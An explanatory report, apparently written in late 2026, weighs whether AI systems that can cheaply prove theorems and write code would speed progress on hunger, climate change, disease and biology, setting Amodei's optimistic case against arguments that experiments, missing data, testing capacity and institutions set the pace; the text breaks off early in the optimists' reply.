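# Whether solving mathematics and software would speed progress on hunger, climate, disease and biology

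## The question, and what solving mathematics and software means

Whether solving mathematics and software would speed progress on hunger, climate change, disease and biology depends on where the delays in science and technology come from. During 2026 AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, settled dozens of others, and came to write nearly all the code at one of the companies that build them. These advances made cognitive labour very cheap, meaning the thinking, reading, calculating and writing that a computer can do without touching anything. Every science involves a good deal of cognitive labour, but most also involve work with cells, patients, soil or power lines, and people disagree about how much of the delay comes from that physical work.

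A bottleneck is the part of a process that limits the speed of the whole, however fast the other parts become. Cheap cognitive labour would bring earlier cures for cancer if cognitive labour is the bottleneck in the research, but it would help little if the bottleneck is the time a tumour takes to respond to a drug.

### What "solved" would mean

For this report, mathematics is solved when anyone can give a machine any well-posed problem and get a correct answer at trivial cost. A problem is well-posed when its statement determines what would count as an answer, even if nobody knows the answer yet. Software is solved when anyone who can specify a program's inputs, required outputs and speed can get a working program at trivial cost. Both definitions require a reliable service available at scale, so a proof of one famous conjecture wouldn't meet them, nor would a machine that succeeds one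 time in twenty.

The word "any" is too strong. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can prove every true mathematical statement, and *The Verifier and Nature*, a chapter in an online survey of what AI does well and badly, centres its account of mathematics on this limit. Another limit in the chapter probably matters more in practice, which is that some calculations stay long however clever the person or machine doing them. The chapter's example is a quantum system of many interacting particles, which ordinary computers cannot in general simulate in a reasonable time. Solved mathematics might yield a proof that no shortcut exists, which would be a correct answer but would not help a chemist who wanted the simulation.

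The requirement that problems be well-posed narrows the definition further. A request for a program that predicts whether a compound will damage a human liver doesn't meet it, because nobody can tell a right program from a wrong one without facts about livers, and someone has to collect any facts that are missing. Much of what people would like from software in medicine or farming therefore falls outside the definition.

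Many mathematicians dislike the word "solved". *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, published by Understanding AI, draws on conversations with more than 20 of them at their world congress in Philadelphia in July 2026. Even those who thought AI might pass them at every mathematical task objected to the word, because answering open problems is only part of what they think mathematics is for. The article retells a story from William Thurston, who early on proved a string of theorems about objects called foliations but explained the ideas less well, and saw other mathematicians leave the field. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) similarly distinguishes progress as working through a checklist of major problems from progress as open-ended inquiry bound up with human purposes. For a farmer or a patient, the checklist sense is mostly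 the relevant one, though a proof nobody understands is hard to put to a new use unless a machine does that part too.

### How near it was in December 2026

In July 2025, AI systems made headlines by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) compares the two events and calls frontier systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).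 *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts about three famous problems solved in each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

Famous problems attract months of expert attention, though, so they're a poor gauge of "any problem, cheaply". OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is a better one. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results across many areas from a model OpenAI had not released. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems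 the model was given.

Leech and colleagues put the computing cost, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is small compared with the years that specialists had spent on some of these problems. Of the results, 42% came with a complete certificate that Lean can check. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal for research mathematics. The answers were therefore cheap and mostly seem correct, but the model was far from able to solve every problem it was given. These were hard open problems, however. The mathematics that engineers and epidemiologists need day to day is usually easier, and for that the definition may already be close to met.

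The best figures for software come from Anthropic itself. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports, from the company's stock-market filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude's share of the code going into Anthropic's products was in the low single digits before February 2025, and it gives a multiple of only eight for the second quarter of 2026. A change in what Anthropic counts may explain some of the startling jump from eight to 45 in one quarter. The filing doesn't define a "contribution", as Montoro points out, or give a figure for how much of the code goes into use without human edits.

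Producing more code doesn't necessarily achieve more, either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the discovery of software security flaws in its note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). For two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, most of the extra flaws disclosed in 2026 showed signs of AI involvement. But databases of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws, and the acceleration was generally weaker among more severe flaws.

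### Cheap checking

Finding an answer and checking it are separate tasks, and in mathematics and programming the checking is unusually quick and can be automated. To use Lean, a proof-checking program, a person or a model writes the statement with every term defined exactly, then writes the proof as a series of steps. Lean tests each step against the rules of logic and the results already in its library, and accepts or rejects the proof without an expert reader. For code, a programmer writes tests, and a computer runs them to see whether the program passes.

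A checker helps AI in two ways. During training, a model proposes a step in a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce more steps like the accepted ones. Because this doesn't require a human example for each round, the model can go beyond what humans have written. *The Verifier and Nature* explains that AlphaProof, the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, learned this way. After training, one can run a thousand attempts and keep whichever passes the check. Pagel notes that no human has read the Riemann proof, so without a checker it would be nearly useless.

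Checking a formal proof settles the original problem only if the formal statement matches that problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed this match for the problems in OpenAI's release. For the Riemann proof, the Lean communities checked that the formal statement matched the informal one, that the code compiled, that it proved the stated theorem and that it didn't rely on a bug in Lean's core. Torres observes that a proof can pass all these checks without anyone learning why the theorem is true. Software tests are weaker than these checks because they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

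A program that checks solutions can take a lot of work to write, even if it is easy to run. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is a collection of unsolved problems, each with a purpose-built program that can recognise a correct solution, although nobody has found one yet. Epoch AI's main cost is paying mathematicians, because the problems and the checking programs take so much work to write.

Results are much harder to check outside mathematics and code, and *The Verifier and Nature* ranks the sciences by this difficulty. A chemist can simulate a molecule, but someone eventually has to make it in a wet lab, a laboratory for experiments on cells, chemicals or tissue. Biology ranks as the hardest of the fields where results can be checked at all. To establish a cause, a biologist has to intervene in a living system that is slow and noisy and may change during the study. In fundamental physics, no instrument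 can reach the relevant energies, so untested theories accumulate.

The ranking fits what AI had achieved by 2026 fairly well, but it is less clear that it determines what AI can achieve next. More than half of OpenAI's October results came without a complete certificate, so the model could evidently produce serious mathematics without an automatic check confirming all of it. How far that ability extends to cell biology is unsettled.

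### Three routes to the physical world

On the results route, people use the theorems and programs themselves. On 24 November 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that it had a proof of the exact value of the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size. Pagel says such multiplications are a basic component of a great deal of code. Another of the year's results concerns the equations of fluid flow, which matter to anyone who models air or water. But such theorems may not change what engineers do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. One of them was a method for the Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, but its theoretical gain is so slight that Aaronson does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. Aaronson also thinks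 that progress in mathematics eventually brings progress in the rest of science and technology, though for hunger or climate change it matters a great deal how long that takes.

The skill route doesn't depend on the theorems being useful. Training on mathematics and code, which provide millions of clear passes and failures, might also make a model better at empirical science, including reading messy data, finding flaws in arguments and designing experiments. This looks plausible for fields close to mathematics. In November 2026 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, developed over months with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Biology is further from mathematics. *Open problems, open mathematics* (Auffinger, 2026) draws on a decade of conversations with scientists to argue that theoretical physics and computer science share much of mathematics' language,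 while the barriers between mathematics and biology are "an order of magnitude higher". That observation is about people, and a model that has read both literatures may not face the same barriers. But it does suggest that being good at proofs is different from knowing which experiment to run.

On the labour route, the same systems do all the thinking that empirical science needs. They read the literature, pick hypotheses, plan experiments, analyse data and write papers, while humans or robots do the physical work. This assumes more than solved mathematics and software in the strict sense, because choosing a good question isn't a well-posed problem. Some mathematicians interviewed by Understanding AI doubted that AI would be good at inventing new theories. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected that doubt to prove wrong, as earlier ones had.

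AI research is the nearest working example of the labour route. By September 2026 Claude was doing 26% of the work of developing Anthropic's new models, up from about zero in February, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026). That month it was also writing over 90% of the company's code. The gap between the two figures roughly measures how much research work remains when AI writes most of the code, even in a field where most experiments run on computers.

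### Invention, deployment and two kinds of speed

Invention is working out how to do something new. Deployment is building, distributing and using a technology that already exists. A household without a dishwasher needs someone to make, deliver and install one, and learning more about how dishwashers work won't shorten the wait by much. Some of the world's worst problems similarly need existing technology to be deployed, while others need something new to be invented.

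Speed can also mean either latency, the time one project takes from start to finish, or throughput, the number of projects finished per year. Cheap cognitive labour can raise throughput a lot by letting scientists run more projects at once, while each project takes about as long as before. Running more projects can also bring the first success sooner. If a hundred teams try a hundred independent ideas at once, the first success tends to come earlier than if one team tries them in turn. The extra teams don't help in this way when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

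Progress means something different in each field. For hunger, it means fewer people regularly going without enough food, and higher harvests count only to the extent that they help achieve this. For climate change, it means lower greenhouse gas emissions each year and, eventually, less warming. For disease, it means fewer deaths and more years of healthy life. Biology has no comparable count, but a fair measure is how well researchers can predict and control the behavior of living systems.

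There are roughly three positions on how much cheap mathematics and software would move these measures. The first is that cheap research labour would carry over to the physical sciences and speed up all of them; Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a version of this view. The second is that experiments, construction and institutions limit the rate of progress, so cheaper research would mostly add to the backlog of ideas waiting to be tested or put into practice. The third, narrower view is that theorems and programs alone would change only some applied sciences. This view concerns the results route, not the labour route, so a person can hold it together with either of the others.

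## The case that cheap research labour would speed every science

The best-known case for a general speed-up of science is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It deals mainly with biology, Amodei's field before AI. He predicts that AI could deliver in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". By the end of that period, he expects reliable prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, the elimination of most cancer and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years.

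Amodei's timeline starts only once "powerful AI" exists. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His examples of its abilities include proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch, and by late 2026 AI was doing both. But the definition also covers biology and engineering, so solving mathematics and software would meet only part of it, and his argument is therefore about the labour route.

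Many biologists have doubted that AI matters much to their field, because it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei calls this the most common misunderstanding of his view. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, runs them through lab robots or tells people which ones to run, and invents new ways of measuring things. The head of a laboratory already works this way with graduate students. That seems a good answer to the objection as stated, since a lab head who does no bench work can still greatly affect what the lab finds. But people or robots still have to do the physical work, and their speed matters.

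### Five limits on what thinking can do

Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to output. Amodei asks the same about thinking. He uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for the extra progress a task yields when more or better thinking goes into it and all else stays the same. These returns can be low when something else is scarce, which he compares to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots.

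He lists five things that limit these returns. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each builds on the last. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even enormously more computing power would extend predictions only slightly further ahead. Fourth, people impose limits through laws, habits and politics, and Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. The last limit is physics, which for example sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

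Because of these limits, Amodei rejects the idea that powerful AI would solve every scientific problem within days. He also rejects the opposite view, that better thinking would add almost nothing because of scarce data and social obstacles, though he doesn't think this is crazy. In biology, he expects the main obstacles to be slow experiments, poor data and complexity, with human constraints coming later, in clinical trials. He expects AI to find ways round some of the limits over time.

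### From a few discoveries to a century of progress

Amodei's first premise is that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that there is about one major discovery a year, and that together these arguably account for more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, better microscopes, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make nerve cells fire by shining light on them. The "more than half" is a guess, but the emphasis on tools is fairly common. Markov Bio, for instance, tells the history of biomedical research as a history of its experimental tools.

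The second premise is that finding such tools depends more on skill than on money or lengthy trial and error. Amodei gives three reasons. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which would be odd if the discoveries came from long random searches. Many of them could have been made years earlier. Successful projects are often scrappy efforts or afterthoughts that nobody expected much from.

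The third premise is that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that a large supply of talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He also thinks everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them, so he estimates 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

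Amodei expects progress to be ten times faster, not a hundred, because some discoveries have to wait for others, and because experiments and new equipment take time and rarely work on the first attempt. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would be a speed-up of at least a hundredfold, so his objection is to the timespan rather than the multiple. A single year is too short for a chain of experiments in which each has to wait for the last. He therefore sees a firm minimum for the latency of each project, but leaves room for a very large rise in throughput.

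Ten times as many tools would produce ten times as much medicine only if the work of applying them also grew tenfold, and much of that work takes place in laboratories and hospitals.

### Was CRISPR late for want of thinking?

CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a discovery that could have come earlier. He describes it as a part of the bacterial immune system, known since the 1980s, that took people another 25 years to repurpose for gene editing. The example is weaker than this suggests, because nobody in the 1980s knew that CRISPR was part of an immune system.

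In 1987, Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues found a strange repeated sequence in the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli*. They needed several months to read that stretch precisely, which a laboratory can now do in a day. Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018), in *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*, recall that it was "hardly possible to predict" what the repeats did, because there was too little other DNA sequence to compare them with.

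The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and spent the next decade studying them. *The Heroes of CRISPR* (Lander, 2016) describes how he worked out their function. In August 2003, Mojica used a search program to compare each spacer, the short stretch of DNA between two repeats, with every known sequence. He had tried this before and found nothing, but the databases had since grown. Of about 4,500 spacers, 88 resembled a known sequence, and two-thirds of those matched viruses or other mobile pieces of DNA that invade microbes. One spacer matched a virus to which the strain carrying it was resistant. Mojica concluded that the spacers were a record of past infections, which the microbe used to defend itself.

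Two French groups also linked the spacers to invading DNA, and all three groups published in 2005. Nobody had made the link for more than fifteen years, and the three groups most likely made it at about the same time because something they all needed had recently become available, probably sequence data.

Lander had a stake in this history because he led the Broad Institute, which was fighting over CRISPR patents. Vence reports in *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* that Lander's article didn't disclose this. However, his account of the early years broadly agrees with that of Ishino and colleagues.

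Some of the delay does seem to have come from a shortage of thinking. Mojica copied out the spacers with a word processor. A program that repeated the search each time the databases grew would have found the first match as soon as it appeared. Four journals then rejected his paper, and it took 18 months to get into print. Ishino and colleagues say that biologists "grossly underappreciated" the 2005 papers even after they were published. The historian Morange writes in *What history tells us XXXVII. CRISPR-Cas* that gene editing came out of an encounter between two separate research programmes, only one of which studied these repeats. A system that had read the literature of both might have brought them together sooner.

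Microbiologists studying yogurt bacteria proved CRISPR's immune function by experiment in 2007, and in 2013 laboratories reported using CRISPR to edit human and mouse cells. About eight years passed between the first published explanation of CRISPR's function and its use as an editing tool, and bench work on its components took up much of that time. Missing data probably account for more than half of the roughly 25 years in Amodei's example. Neglect and slow judgement account for a few more years, and experiments for much of the rest.

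Amodei has two decent replies. The first is that once the data existed, thinking was enough. WBUR (2016) reports Lander's conclusion that the discovery of the repeats, their function and a key RNA component all came from big data, not bench experiments. Public databases may well hold other discoveries of this size that nobody has had time to look for. The second is that rapid sequencing was itself an invention, and better thinking might have produced it sooner too. This is plausible, but it means CRISPR alone can't support the argument, which also requires that a lack of thinking delayed the earlier tools.

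### Do the successes mislead?

Amodei's evidence that skill drives discovery comes only from successes. His list of famous tools leaves out equally able people who spent years on methods that failed, and without them it is hard to tell how much skill improves the odds. Some scientists may also succeed repeatedly because one great discovery brings them more money, better equipment and stronger students for the next attempt. And some of the tools on the list did need large budgets, including genome sequencing. The US government began a 15-year programme in 1990 to read the human genome.

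The best answer to this is that cheap labour lets researchers make up for failures with more attempts. If nine methods in ten fail, ten times as many attempts should give about ten times as many successes. But this works only if most of the failures happen on a computer. A method that fails after two years in a wet lab has used up two years of laboratory time, which would be the scarce resource.

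Past successes may also be a poor guide to the problems that remain. *We Haven't Really Cracked the Code of Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the "first step fallacy", the assumption that hard problems are just further along the same path as easy ones. CRISPR can treat sickle cell disease, which comes from a fault in a single gene, but few conditions have such a simple cause, and many arise from a mixture of genes, behaviour and circumstances. This objection weakens Amodei's forecast less than it might seem to, because the forecast is a multiple of what humans would achieve unaided over the next century, and they would face the same harder problems. The objection would be stronger if the harder problems needed more experiments relative to the thinking involved, which seems quite possible in biology.

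The premise that most discoveries are independent is weaker than it looks. CRISPR and genome sequencing are both on Amodei's list, but CRISPR's function stayed hidden until genome sequencing had filled the databases. Biologists now have everything on the list, so more directions are open at once than in 1987, when CRISPR sequences were first reported. Amodei also makes some allowance for dependence by predicting a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one.

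Niko McCarty replies directly to Amodei in *Levers for Biological Progress*, arguing that tools such as CRISPR ultimately derive from a deeper understanding of cells, which requires faster experiments and better measurements. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. On this view, people have to improve wet-lab methods before AI can do its best work. Amodei could answer that better wet-lab methods are among the discoveries he expects AI to make. McCarty partly agrees, describing AI and laboratory methods as a chicken-and-egg problem. They disagree mainly about how much a very capable AI could do with biologists' current data and instruments.

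### Problems that unlock other problems

Amodei is counting on general researchers to find many tools. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads scientific work at Google DeepMind, puts more weight on choosing the right problem. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) uses the term "root node" for a basic problem whose solution would make it possible to solve many others. If such problems exist, a modest amount of research on them could have disproportionately large effects.

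His leading example is predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one structure in the laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, and its database now covers more than 200 million proteins. More than three million scientists have used it, for work that includes studying malaria and finding enzymes that break down plastic.

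Kohli also explains that the problem suited AI because it had an enormous number of possible shapes to search, a clear measure of success, and a large stock of structures that experimenters had worked out over decades. The last condition matters most here, because an equally fundamental problem may have no such data, and somebody would then have to collect it before an AI could learn from it. Even in this example, solving the root problem has left open some questions that build on it, such as how proteins move and what they do in the body.

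DeepMind's materials research shows more clearly what can remain to be done after a prediction. Its GNoME system predicted 380,000 new stable materials, which Kohli equates to 800 years of scientific progress. But he also says that researchers still have to make and test the most promising candidates, and a battery company can't use a material until someone has done that. The root node argument is strongest when other scientists need the prediction itself, as they often did with protein structures.

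### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a conclusion much like Amodei's without relying on the history of biology. They compare the growth of AI and human research effort, measuring AI effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much. The computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the work a model could do with a given amount of computing was growing about tenfold a year, so AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so AI effort was growing roughly 600 times as fast.

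Their forecast begins when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, because fast growth makes little difference while the effort is still small. They thought AI would probably reach that point by 2045, and possibly much sooner. In their conservative scenario, AI effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. In their aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over a decade.

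More research effort doesn't produce progress in proportion, for two reasons. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from the economics of growth to allow for both:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times the effort speeds up research only about thirtyfold at first. They set β at 2.4, which makes each further advance harder than the last. With 4% growth in researchers, the formula gives technological growth of 1.25% a year, close to the historical rate. Sustaining ten times that rate for a decade would require research effort to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow 40% a year, a total rise of roughly 600-fold. By their calculation,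 a ten-million-fold rise would bring over 300 years of progress in the decade.

This formula leaves out experiments and equipment, which the two researchers acknowledge would hold progress back. To allow for this, they split research effort into 70% thinking and 30% physical inputs, based on the share of US research spending that goes on labour. If physical inputs don't grow at all, thinking must grow roughly 7,400-fold, which they round up to 10,000. Later they give the conservative growth in AI effort as ten billion-fold. Their own table gives ten million-fold, which is still a thousand times what they need.

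The weak point in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is how their formula combines thinking with physical work. It lets enough extra thinking make up for any shortage of laboratories. A footnote tries another version, credited to Phil Trammell, in which AI researchers first take on the tasks that many can do at once. Each further addition then helps less, until almost all that remains is waiting for experiments that must happen in order. In this version, a ten-million-fold rise in effort gives technological growth of about 20% a year, or 13 times a normal rate of 1.5%. That still looks like a century of progress in a decade, but it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that "the case no longer seems clear". The result therefore depends much more on how research combines thinking with experiments than on whether AI effort grows fivefold or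 25-fold a year.

Proponents have several replies to the worry that experiments would still limit progress. With so much cheap research labour, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results as fully as possible. They could also reanalyse old data and, in some fields, replace experiments with simulations. AI systems could master several sciences at once, which few people manage. These are good reasons to expect more from each experiment, but they don't quantify the gain.

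They also reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest field. They say a century of progress in a decade could happen even with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects advanced fast enough. This may well be enough to defend their overall forecast, but it can't serve as a forecast for disease, because they expect drug development to speed up less than fields that can rely on reasoning or simulation.

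### Less confidence about hunger and climate

Amodei is less confident about economic development than about inventing technology, because development faces many human constraints, including corruption, weak institutions and distrust of effective treatments. He still hopes that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, about twice what the fastest-growing East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century. He presents this as a goal to work for rather than the default outcome.

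Amodei suggests that better crops, farming methods and supply chains could bring a second Green Revolution, like the rise in harvests that saved millions from hunger in the twentieth century. On climate change, he expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat, and to make cutting emissions so much cheaper that many objections to it would no longer hold. Both ideas are reasonable, but he gives each only a short paragraph and doesn't argue for them as he does for biology, where he names the discoveries that matter most and explains why more thinking would bring them sooner.

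## The case that experiments, construction and institutions set the pace

Many sceptics of Amodei's forecast accept that AI can do much of the thinking in science, but argue that most of the delay comes from elsewhere. Their four arguments concern the time experiments take, facts that nobody has measured, the cost of testing ideas, and the permission and building work that new technology needs. These limits are of three kinds: a ceiling, which no amount of time or money would raise; a delay, which postpones a result without preventing it; and a cost, which somebody can remove by paying.

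### Waiting for cells and animals

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists the waits in a typical biomedical project. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and in some disease models the first useful result comes only after the animals have aged. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. McCarty writes that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week, because each of several steps takes between a few hours and a day. McCarty also notes that human cells divide only about once a day, while *E. coli* bacteria divide about every 20 minutes in good conditions.

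Blekhman uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to work out what faster thinking would do to such a project. If thinking takes up a share p of the project's time, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a research project's time. Doing them 100 times faster would shorten the project by just under 5%, so a five-year project would end about three months early. Speeding up these tasks could make a project ten times faster only if they now took at least 90% of its time.

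The 5% is only an illustration, and it leaves out other kinds of thinking, such as data analysis. The formula also assumes that the rest of the project stays the same. Blekhman notes that experiments fail and scientists have to repeat them. Some of those failures come from a poor choice of experiment or a misreading of the last one. Better thinking would prevent some of them, even though they appear in the timetable as laboratory time. Other failures have causes that nobody could find by reading. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing in his laboratory. After investigating for six months, his team found that a chemical was leaching from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction.

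Blekhman's most useful example is Capable, a San Francisco company that announced it could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system uses AI to design drugs. To save time, Capable built its own facility for animal tests, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the reorganised laboratory, which seems right. But if reorganising a laboratory can save that much time, a good part of the usual wait must be time spent in queues, which money can shorten.

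The delay that remains after that lengthens the wait for each result more than it reduces the number of results produced over time. For some questions the wait is very long. Learning a drug's effects over twenty years takes at least twenty years, unless some earlier sign reliably predicts them.

### Facts nobody has measured

Some questions can't be answered by thinking harder about existing data. Reis-Filho and Chang asked two teams of AI agents to revisit 20 important decisions in the drug industry, using only the evidence that existed at the time of each decision. The agents sometimes chose better than the original decision-makers, but in other cases they repeated the mistake because the evidence for the right choice did not exist yet. Without a count of each, it is hard to tell which was more common. The agents may also have learned in training how some of the drugs turned out, so the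 repeated mistakes are probably better evidence than the improvements.

Reis-Filho and Chang also describe a case from small-cell lung cancer. Tumours shed DNA into the blood, but the amount before treatment didn't predict which patients would respond to platinum chemotherapy. After one round of treatment, the amount had more than halved in every patient who responded. Doctors needed a blood sample taken after that round, however well they analysed the first one.

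Biologists lack basic facts even about simple cells. McCarty points out that hundreds of genes in *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, have unknown functions. Current instruments can measure only a tiny fraction of a cell's molecules at once, and most record a single moment, so they miss how the cell changes. Even a precise intervention can have puzzling results. When scientists deleted a gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns, while the rest survived and appeared normal.

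In most such cases, the limit lasts only until somebody takes the measurement. It is permanent where no measurement could be precise enough, as with the chaotic systems on Amodei's list.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. It divides the work of science into having ideas, finding the best one and testing it. The title refers to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances through conjectures and refutations. The company argues that AI agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly cheap, but that refutations are still "physical and institutional", and therefore slow and costly. It thinks the gap between ideas and tests is widening in most fields.

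Google DeepMind develops some of the systems that produce these ideas, including an agent called Co-Scientist, so it has good reason to emphasise what they can do. That makes its concession about testing more credible. But the company also urges governments to fund access to AI agents and more laboratory capacity, and it stands to gain because both would make its products more useful.

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, adds that even a slow and expensive biomedical test answers only part of the question. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that physical testing will stay expensive without heavy investment, so automated idea generation would just move the backlog to the laboratory.

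The argument is that AI can add ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year. If AI lengthens its list from 100 ideas to 100,000, the laboratory still tests 20, so it gains only if those 20 are better than the ones its scientists would have picked. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay suggests checking this by testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones to see whether the top ones succeed more often.

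Researchers do report such a queue. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Respondents reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A backlog isn't necessarily a problem, though. Google DeepMind acknowledges that most scientists already have plenty of ideas, and a longer list does no harm if they can tell which ideas deserve a test.

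This limit is mainly financial. Twice as many laboratories could run about twice as many tests a year, although each test would still take as long.

### Permission and construction

Much of the waiting Blekhman describes is administrative. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and most proposals need years of revision first. Scientists also need approval for research on people, animals and dangerous microbes, and university lawyers negotiate agreements to share data and materials. Each of these steps can take many months. Clean energy projects also wait for permits and grid connections.

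Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a better drug is more likely to pass its trial, but the organisers still have to recruit patients, follow them and satisfy regulators. The essay responds to Amodei's suggestion that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo compares the problem to London's housing shortage, where builders have known for centuries how to construct homes but planning rules and local opposition stop them.

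Some of this office work, such as reviewing grants and drafting contracts, consists of reading and writing, and AI could probably do a lot of it if institutions allowed that. Google DeepMind notes that reviewers often aren't allowed to use AI, though many do so in secret. Scientists are also using AI to write more and more applications and papers, which may be making the queues longer.

Construction can hold up medicine too. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025) that the main obstacle to better medicine is an economy that is too small. They say no amount of medical research in 1925 could have produced an MRI scanner. Its magnet needs liquid helium, which required plants and distribution networks that didn't exist until the middle of the century. The scanner also needs sensitive radio electronics from the 1940s and affordable computers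 from the 1970s. Similarly, Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it was largely a laboratory curiosity until wartime investment in the 1940s made large-scale fermentation possible.

Duraisamy (2025) adds in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that testing an idea at full scale may require a whole factory. Construction can therefore slow invention as well as deployment.

People could choose to shorten the wait for permission. Blekhman wants funders to decide within four weeks and journals to review and publish papers within two. He thinks AI will eventually transform science if institutions change. Construction takes time as well as money, so even a company with unlimited money needs time to build a factory.

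### How the optimists answer

Optimists reply that AI can choose better experiments, run more of them at once and invent better instruments. These replies work better against some of the four arguments than others.

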